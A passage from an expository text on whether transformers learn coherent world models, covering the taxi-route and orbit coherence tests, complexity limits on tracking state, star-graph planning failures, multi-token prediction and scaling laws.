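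*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only rule is that nobody can play in a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh encodes nothing about the state of the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's predicted move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

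"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also proves that a model which is exactly right about the possible next tokens after every history is right about all longer continuations. The Connect Four model shows that this doesn't hold for models that are almost always right. Two boards may allow the same next hundred moves and differ only after that, so a test has to compare longer continuations. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which groups histories by the endings that can complete them, suggests how to do this.

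### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training text gives a starting intersection, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW, followed by an end marker. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training texts contain no map.

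The taxi records gave only the start and end of each trip, so the researchers generated three sets of routes. The first used the shortest paths. The second used the shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third used random walks. The researchers trained transformers on each set.

All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

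The researchers then used two tests of coherence:

- *Sequence compression* tests whether a network merges equivalent histories. The researchers take two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and sample 30 continuations from the network after one of them, using only turns with a probability above 1%. The pair passes if every one of those turns also has a probability above 1% after the other route.
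- *Sequence distinction* tests whether a network separates different states. The researchers look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's predictions reflect. Precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real.

A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures.

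| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is very strict. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%. With 30 continuations of, say, 50 turns, each pair has to pass 1,500 checks, so if failures are independent, one in about 2,200 turns would halve the score. The result also depends on the 1% threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.99, but its recall on the distinction test fell to 0.11. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the network has learned half of Manhattan. The other two networks did badly on the distinction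 test at every threshold, so their low scores are harder to attribute to the choice of threshold.

Vafa and colleagues used the random-walk network to generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then had a program draw the street map those routes implied. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map included streets labelled northwest that left the intersection facing east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. About a fifth of the routes contained an illegal turn. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets.

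They also tested the networks on detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
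| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest-path texts averaged about 41 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would put at least one detour in roughly a third of the routes. About the same share failed, which suggests that the model usually couldn't complete a route after one unexpected turn. This is because shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so learning to recover from one does not lower the training loss. Random walks often include such turns.

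### A good map and bad directions

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network. It examined the network's internals and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Interventions showed that the network uses this map to navigate. The paper argues that a network can learn the streets well and still fail to navigate them reliably.

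The earlier reconstruction could not separate these two things because it drew every illegal turn as a false street. By the three standards, the map can be decoded and the network uses it, but the routes the network writes are not fully coherent.

The training objective also affects how coherent the internal model is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks, but had it predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The map reconstructed from its routes was visibly closer to the real streets. Training on this data therefore does not have to produce an incoherent model.

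Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on recall, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Replacing a tenth of the moves with random legal ones left 5% of the championship network's games valid, compared with 97% for the other. Apparently, Othello-GPT's many local rules can together form a board that is consistent across histories, at least when it has learned them from random games.

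Vafa and colleagues tested eight large language models on a logic puzzle with clues about who sat in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged a further clue possible after one set and impossible after the other. Its score on this test, called compression, was 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them through written questions because they lacked access to the models' token probabilities.

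### What carries over to a new task

The taxi tests check whether a network is consistent on the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's knowledge carries over to new tasks. They fine-tuned networks on very small datasets and examined how the networks generalised. A few examples never determine the answer for a new input, so the network's answer depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some answers over others. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

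In noughts and crosses, for example, an experimenter could give every position on the board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled games. The lists 5, 2, 9, 4 and 9, 4, 5, 2 lead to the same position. If the network generalises from the board, it should give both lists the same label, even if neither was among the 100. The experimenter repeats this with many random labellings and calculates two measures:

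respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both measures are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 treats inputs with the same state alike, but also fails to distinguish inputs with different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

One test used a walker that can step left, step right or stay put on a line of five squares. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks scored high on a line of two squares, and their scores fell as the line grew longer.

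On Othello, a transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. A transformer with random starting parameters, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not improved either score.

The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next. On the five-square line, the three middle squares all allow the same three moves. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing two positions was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a network represents squares less accurately when they don't affect the next move.

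However, pretraining helped a great deal on other new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random parameters. Random labels are an especially hard test because they don't depend on any simple feature of the board, such as the number of discs. The pretrained network evidently contained useful information about the board, but it didn't base its predictions on whole positions when it had only 100 randomly labelled examples.

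### A law of gravity that fits no formula

In the best-known part of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The tokens encoded each planet's coordinates at regular intervals, rounded to one of 7,000 values per axis. The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, the mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating each planet's last position.

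In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state. Its generalisations had little in common with those of a learner given the true state. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

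They then tested it on gravity itself. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂, at a distance r, is

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After fine-tuning it on about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a search program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The program found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple learner with access to the true state.

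All five formulas describe the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. They show that no simple law fits those predictions, but they don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. A search program will return a formula even when it is fitting mostly errors.

A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the coordinates reveal very little about m₁. In the force test, the researchers made up for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system, which are enough to determine the effect of the masses and leave only the distance to vary. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the best formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

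In a related task, Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, although their training data included plenty of physics. The experiment was small, with five solar systems, and it tested whether the models could identify that Newton's law applied, as well as whether they had learned it.

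### Kepler's way of predicting an orbit

A network doesn't need forces to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses before Isaac Newton explained why. The position of a planet on its ellipse follows from Kepler's equation,

M = E − e sin E,

where M is an angle that grows at a constant rate, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that fixes the planet's position. A network could work out the ellipse from earlier positions and then continue along it. The simulator that produced the training data also solved Kepler's equation. So although Newton's laws explain the orbits, the program that wrote the text did not need to calculate a force at each step.

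This is a good reply to the failure on forces but a weaker one to the broader test, because an ellipse and a place on it contain much the same information as a position and a velocity. A network that encoded the ellipse would have most of the information needed to recognise similar states, though perhaps in a form that fine-tuning on 100 examples could not easily use.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the failure, starting with the tokens. Before training, each of the 7,000 coordinate values has its own unrelated list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring values are close together in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, linear probes recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the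 network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of vocabulary size on a simpler task, predicting a wave. With V possible values and D training tokens, the error in the recovered map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of values requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The researchers then gave the network the orbit coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Small errors now built up as it continued an orbit, and the planet's predicted path often ended in the sun or went off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, and the network then predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with tokens.

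The network's representations depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the forces better, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines the next one approximately. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, M the star's mass and Δt the time step, then

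**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM Δt² **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of gravity. A network that receives only two positions almost has to calculate something like this pull. A network with a longer history can instead fit an ellipse, which is less sensitive to noise, and the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse over Newton's method of calculating the pull of gravity.

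These experiments show that a transformer can represent forces, but the conditions were easier than in the original study. Each system had one planet, and gravity had the same strength in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The networks also predicted numbers instead of tokens. Linear probes show only that the forces are decodable, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the networks could use them for a new task.

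Fine-tuning may also be a poor way to find out what a network has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to a new task can corrupt the physics it already represents. If so, a network that fails after fine-tuning may have represented the structure beforehand and lost it. That loss would still matter to anyone who wants to fine-tune the network for scientific work.

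### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activation across all pixels can also be plotted as a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

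Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw a picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy that picture, starting from random parameters. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses it throughout. Changing one of its parameters might open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network's neurons show irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the final picture. Changing its parameters distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

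Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles a single idea, such as symmetry, with several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly even in large language models. They expect this to harm a model's ability to generalise from few examples, create something new or keep learning.

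Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. It apparently had no single procedure for adding up objects. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned either a general procedure or just enough separate ones to cover the common cases. Correct answers don't show which it learned, just as the finished skull doesn't show which network drew it.

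The skull experiment also differs greatly from language modelling. Each network learned just one picture, so gradient descent had no other skulls from which to learn that skulls are symmetrical. People chose which networks to breed, and because people like symmetry, they often selected for it early on. The comparison shows that a disorganised network can produce a perfect output, but not that large models trained on varied text are disorganised in the same way.

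By contrast, the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent processes kept the processes separate, and longer contexts did not change this.

### Whether more data repairs the damage

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether making a network's representations easier to compress helps it generalise. They trained a small second network to compress the main network's activations or attention weights, and penalised the main network when these were hard to compress. On division modulo 97, a transformer with ordinary weight decay typically took 98,000 training steps to generalise to new problems. With the best version of the extra penalty, it took 8,000.

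This supports the idea that the loss alone does not determine a network's representation, and that the representation affects how fast the network learns. But Sheppard and colleagues have tried the method only on small networks, and its fastest version can't be used on ordinary text because it needs a fixed place for every possible input.

They find mixed evidence about large language models. The orderly curves that models use for counting characters, and similar shapes for weekdays and colours, look like unified representations. But they also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that kept its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce.

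In the taxi experiment, the variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths, and 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million, yet it was no more coherent and handled detours no better. The network trained on random walks had the same number of parameters as the traffic network and only three times as many routes, but it did far better on both. The Othello results suggest the same, but less clearly, because there were over a hundred times as many random games as championship games.

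Larger models trained on more text may still learn rarer distinctions, since these account for more of the remaining loss once a model has learned the common ones. More text of the same kind doesn't change the share of tokens that each distinction affects, but more varied text can increase that share, as the random walks did for wrong turns.

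## What one forward pass cannot compute, and what the training objective fails to teach

More varied training text doesn't help if a network has too few steps for the computation. A forward pass runs through the same layers whether the next token is a comma or the result of a long calculation. A longer context gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but each position still goes through the same number of layers. The number of sequential steps is therefore fixed, and predicting some tokens may require more. Even when a network has enough layers, training may fail to teach it how to use them.

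### Following one item through many swaps

Suppose a text contains this program, followed by its output:

```
x = ["A", "B", "C", "D", "E"]
x[0], x[2] = x[2], x[0]
x[2], x[4] = x[4], x[2]
x[1], x[4] = x[4], x[1]
x[0], x[3] = x[3], x[0]
print(x.index("A"))
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0. Each of the four middle lines swaps two items, and the last line prints the position of A.

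| Positions swapped | List afterwards | Position of A |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | C B A D E | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | C B E D A | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | C A E D B | 1 |
| 0 and 3 | D A E C B | 1 |

The output is 1. After many random swaps, A is about equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so a network that can't follow the swaps has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The obvious way to follow them takes one step per swap, because the effect of a swap on A depends on where A already is. With 1,000 swaps, a 32-layer network using this method runs out of layers long before the last swap.

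A faster method combines the swaps before looking at A. Together, the first two swaps move the item at position 0 to 4, the item at 4 to 2, and the item at 2 to 0. The last two exchange the items at positions 1 and 4, and those at 0 and 3. A network can work out both combinations at the same time and then join them, which takes A from 0 to 4 and then to 1. Four swaps therefore take two rounds. Each extra round doubles the number of swaps the network can combine, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000.

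### The limit on fixed depth

Complexity theorists study such parallel methods using logic circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates. These are unrelated to the circuits that researchers trace inside networks. A logic circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth for inputs of any length, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length.

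In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that for a text of n tokens, each number in the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, enough to label every position. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) showed that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

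TC⁰ includes some kinds of state tracking. To tell whether a light is on after many presses of a switch, a network can count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a similar method for tracking rearrangements of three items. Every rearrangement of a triangle's corners is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip. A network can therefore count the flips and add up the rotations, reversing the direction of any rotation that comes after an odd number of flips.

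No such method is known for five items. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth transformer could follow five items through any number of swaps, then TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on swap programs depends on that assumption.

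Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that the same problem can appear in Python code, in stories where people trade coins, and in lists of chess moves. Their chess result assumes a notation that gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. The usual notation, which Karvonen's networks read, also names the piece and may make the board easier to track. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses permutations written as Python assignments to test whether models can track a program's state over long runs.

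A recurrent network can compose permutations with a single layer because it carries the current arrangement from one token to the next. This also forces it to process a training text in order. A transformer can process all the tokens at once, which makes it efficient to train at scale but limits what it can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff.

The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length. It doesn't rule out a transformer that follows 50 swaps perfectly, or one that usually gives the right answer after 1,000.

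### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read tokens. A shortcut is a network that reproduces an automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are tokens. Every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, because a network can repeatedly combine steps in pairs. Many automata also have shortcuts of fixed depth. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough, because a network can find where the walker last hit a wall.

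Transformers also learn shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 tokens from 19 automata. For every automaton, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. But training was unstable, and more complex automata needed deeper networks.

The shortcuts were also brittle. On the light-switch task, the transformers seem to have counted the flips and then recalled whether that count was odd, although the task only requires tracking whether the light is on or off. They made more mistakes when a sequence contained an unusual number of flips, and their accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, which updates its state one token at a time, made no errors in either case.

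Liu and colleagues then hid most of the states from the training data for permutations of five objects. The LSTM still learned the task, but transformers sometimes failed when few states were revealed. This is relevant to language because ordinary text only occasionally reveals the state of the process that generates it.

### How trained models compose permutations

To examine the methods that trained models use, Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already pretrained on ordinary text, to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 permutations. They then changed the first permutation in a sequence and, at one layer, restored the original activations over a stretch of positions starting with the first. If a model combines permutations in pairs, restoring a short stretch should be enough to recover the original answer in the early layers, and the length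 needed should grow exponentially with depth.

The models fit this pattern. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the permutations one by one. They also found no model that used the fixed-depth method for three objects, although one exists.

Some models first used a heuristic called parity, which is whether a permutation amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. A network can compute parity in a few layers. For five objects, it rules out half of the 120 arrangements, which reduces the loss from 6.91 bits to 5.91. These models learned parity across the whole sequence early in training and learned to work out the rest later. Models with and without the parity step were nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, then became much less accurate, though those without it generally coped with longer sequences than those with it.

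The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which method a model learned. Good predictions on the training task don't show which method a model learned, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for addition. It is unknown whether language models use either method to follow a story or a program.

### How many layers are enough?

Fixed depth limits a transformer less if a few extra layers greatly extend the length of input it can handle. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track any finite-state machine over n tokens. So for any such machine, there is a 32-layer transformer that can track it over about 54 tokens, and an 80-layer one that can do so over about 220,000. Networks can also exceed these guaranteed lengths.

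To see what depth trained networks need, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on permutations of five objects. They recorded the greatest length n at which a network was still at least 95% accurate. The results closely followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

By this formula, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 313. Doubling the number of permutations takes about five more layers. Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations, so reaching 313 would take a width of about 2⁴⁹ if the trend continued.

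Pairing works for swaps because any sequence of them amounts to one of only 120 permutations. Most programs have far more possible states. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a network couldn't store a table of what half the program does to each state. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that depth growing with log n is probably not enough for problems such as solving systems of linear equations. If it were, every problem that a computer can solve efficiently would also have a very fast parallel solution, which most researchers doubt.

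### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought gives a model more sequential steps, because each forward pass adds a token that the next pass can build on. For the swap program, the model could write out the list after every swap. Each new list requires only one swap, so the same few layers are enough however long the program is.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem solvable by a logic circuit with T gates. In effect, each token can record the output of one gate for later passes to look up. If the number of written tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the paper's experiments, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on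 permutations and other tasks that seem to need many sequential steps, especially for shallow networks.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with log n, where n is the input length, but much more if it grows in proportion to n. For 1,000 swaps, ten rounds of computation inside a deep network may be enough, but ten written tokens are not generally a substitute for those rounds.

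Written steps can also make a model more reliable. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write each state and to attend mostly to recent tokens. The transformers learned to update the state step by step, and they remained accurate on longer sequences and on unusual numbers of flips.

During pretraining, however, the model can't write out its own intermediate steps. It has to predict the next token in the text in one forward pass, using only the steps the author wrote down.

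### The search that a proof leaves out

A published proof rarely shows how its author found it. Consider a textbook proof that x² is continuous at 3, which means that x² stays within any chosen distance ε of 9 as long as x is close enough to 3. The proof might begin "Let δ = min(1, ε/7)" and continue as follows. If x is within δ of 3, then x is less than 4, so x + 3 is less than 7, and

|x² − 9| = |x − 3| · |x + 3| < (ε/7) · 7 = ε.

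The author found the 7 by working backwards from the last line. But the 7 appears in the first line, so a model has to predict it before reading the calculation that explains it. The missing symbol in Hartshorne's proof is easier to predict in this respect, because the reasoning behind it is on the preceding page.

A large model can probably find this 7 in one pass, or recall it from similar proofs. But a research paper may begin with a construction that took its author months to find. No theorem shows that any particular construction is impossible to find in one pass, but there are results about search in general. One standard search problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that fixed-depth transformers can't solve exactly for inputs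 of every length, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

When one pass can't complete the search, the model can do no better than spread probability over the candidates. If 1,000 constructions look equally plausible, the loss on that choice is about 10 bits. A predictor with unlimited time might have almost no loss there, as with pseudorandom text. Later tokens are often much easier to predict, because once the construction appears, the rest of the proof only has to show that it works. A model can therefore have a low average loss on proofs and still be unable to choose the constructions they depend on.

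This also affects the proofs a model writes. If it starts writing immediately, it picks one of its guesses and continues as if someone had found that construction by careful search. A chain of thought lets it try several constructions first. However, published proofs rarely show such a search, so a model has to learn how to search from other text or later training.

### A star-shaped graph

A network may also fail to learn a choice that it could compute in one pass. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a graph shaped like a star. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the task is to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

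12→40, 9→66, 7→31, 40→85, 58→9, 7→12, 85→23, 31→58; start 7, goal 66.

The answer is 7, 31, 58, 9, 66. The only hard choice is the node after 7, which could be 12 or 31. To choose correctly, a network can start from 66 and look up the preceding node three times, which gives 9, 58 and 31. For each node after that, it only has to find the connection that starts at the current node and copy the node it leads to.

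In ordinary training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts 58, it has already received 31, even if it would have predicted 12 instead. It can therefore learn to predict the rest of the path by copying, without learning how to choose the right arm.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. A small transformer wrote the correct path 49.8% of the time with two arms, 19.1% with five and 8.1% with ten, about what it would get by picking an arm at random. The following table gives the results on five-node paths for GPT-2 Large, which had been pretrained on text.

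| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Path written backwards from the goal | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Earlier path tokens hidden | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

When the researchers gave a network trained in the usual way the first node of a random arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The network had learned to copy very well. Writing the path backwards made the task easy because only one connection leads into each node, so every step is a single lookup.

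The last row of the table shows that GPT-2 Large could compute the hard choice in one pass. Here the researchers replaced the earlier path tokens with a blank symbol, so the network couldn't copy from them and had to work out the whole path from the list of connections. It learned the nodes near the goal first and worked back towards the centre. Training on the later tokens rewarded it for learning one or two lookups before it could do all three.

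In ordinary training, the network learns to predict those later tokens by copying, so only the first choice can train it to plan. A network that has learned two of the three lookups still gets that choice wrong about as often as before, so its loss barely improves. If each lookup had ten possible versions, there would be 1,000 combinations, and only one would reliably give the right answer. To check this explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first choice alone. With two arms, it was right 50.2% of the time, about chance, so the choice is hard to learn even when there is nothing to copy.

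These results count against premise 2 of the argument from hard text, because training did not lower the loss on the token that selects the arm, even though the network could have done the computation. They don't contradict the chain rule of probability, since a perfect next-token predictor would choose the right arm, which would lower the loss on that token by 1 bit when there are two arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary text. They tested only fairly small models, and a model that had seen path-finding explained step by step might learn the task easily. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding the path did not work consistently. GPT-2 Large failed completely with that method on graphs with two arms and paths of 20 nodes.

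The star graph is also an extreme case, since nothing between the first choice and the goal rewards partial progress. The rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned are different, because even a rough guess at the rhyme helps predict earlier words in the line. A model can gradually learn to plan from such text. A proof that depends on one unexplained construction may be more like the star graph.

### Predicting several tokens or the next internal state

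Developers can change the objective so that training rewards looking further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the network also predicts tokens two or more places ahead, without first reading the ones in between. After training, developers can discard the extra outputs and use the model as an ordinary next-token predictor. Another approach trains the network to predict its own next internal state. In one network trained on taxi routes, this made its routes fit the real street map better.

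Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token prediction makes a network's representations of histories more similar when those histories lead to the same future. This should help the network merge equivalent histories, but it can also create a new kind of error. They show why with a tiny network trained on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E.

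With ordinary training, the network learns that C follows A. With two-token training, it also has to predict E two steps after A. Since both C and D lead to E, the two-step loss strengthens the link from A to D as well as the link from A to C, even though the move from A to D never occurs in the data.

Larger transformers showed the same effect when they learned to find paths through graphs of 100 nodes. Zhong and colleagues compared legal moves with illegal ones that led towards the same later token. When the network predicted four tokens instead of one, the average probability of the illegal move rose from 27 to 104 in a million on random graphs, and from 22 to 133 in a million on street-like graphs. The total probability of all illegal moves rose from 0.5% to 1.5% on random graphs and from 0.2% to 1.1% on street-like graphs. These probabilities are small, but a route is invalid if it contains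 even one illegal move.

The proposed remedy adds a loss on internal states. When the network predicts several steps ahead, training pulls the predicted state towards the one the network reaches after reading the true tokens in between. Because that state depends on the actual path, this should discourage impossible jumps. Training also pulls the prediction towards the network's representation of the target token. With four-token prediction, the probability of the illegal move fell to 63 and 82 in a million on the two kinds of graph, still higher than with ordinary training.

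Zhong and colleagues also trained networks on the shortest-path taxi routes that Vafa and colleagues had used. The table gives the networks' scores on the coherence tests, where a perfect model would score 1, and the share of routes that were still valid when random legal turns replaced 1% of the networks' choices.

| Training | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid with detours |
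|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens and internal states | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

The combined method was better at treating equivalent histories alike and at recovering from detours. But it was slightly worse at separating different states, as one would expect if looking ahead makes a network treat histories that share part of their future more alike. All the networks were far from coherent and scored well below the larger network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks with ordinary next-token prediction. Since size and the amount of data had made little difference in the earlier experiments, more varied routes seem to have helped far more than a new objective.

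## Whether lower loss goes with greater ability

The networks trained on star graphs and taxi routes lowered their loss without learning to plan or to recover from a detour. Developers have measured both loss and ability in large language models for years, and these measurements are relevant to premise 2 of the argument from hard text, that training lowers the loss on tokens that require real computation. If the premise is right, models should become able to do harder tasks as their loss falls.

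### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. A common version is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is an estimate of the entropy floor, the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

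If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. A developer who multiplies parameters and data by the same factor every year should therefore see the loss fall by less each year.

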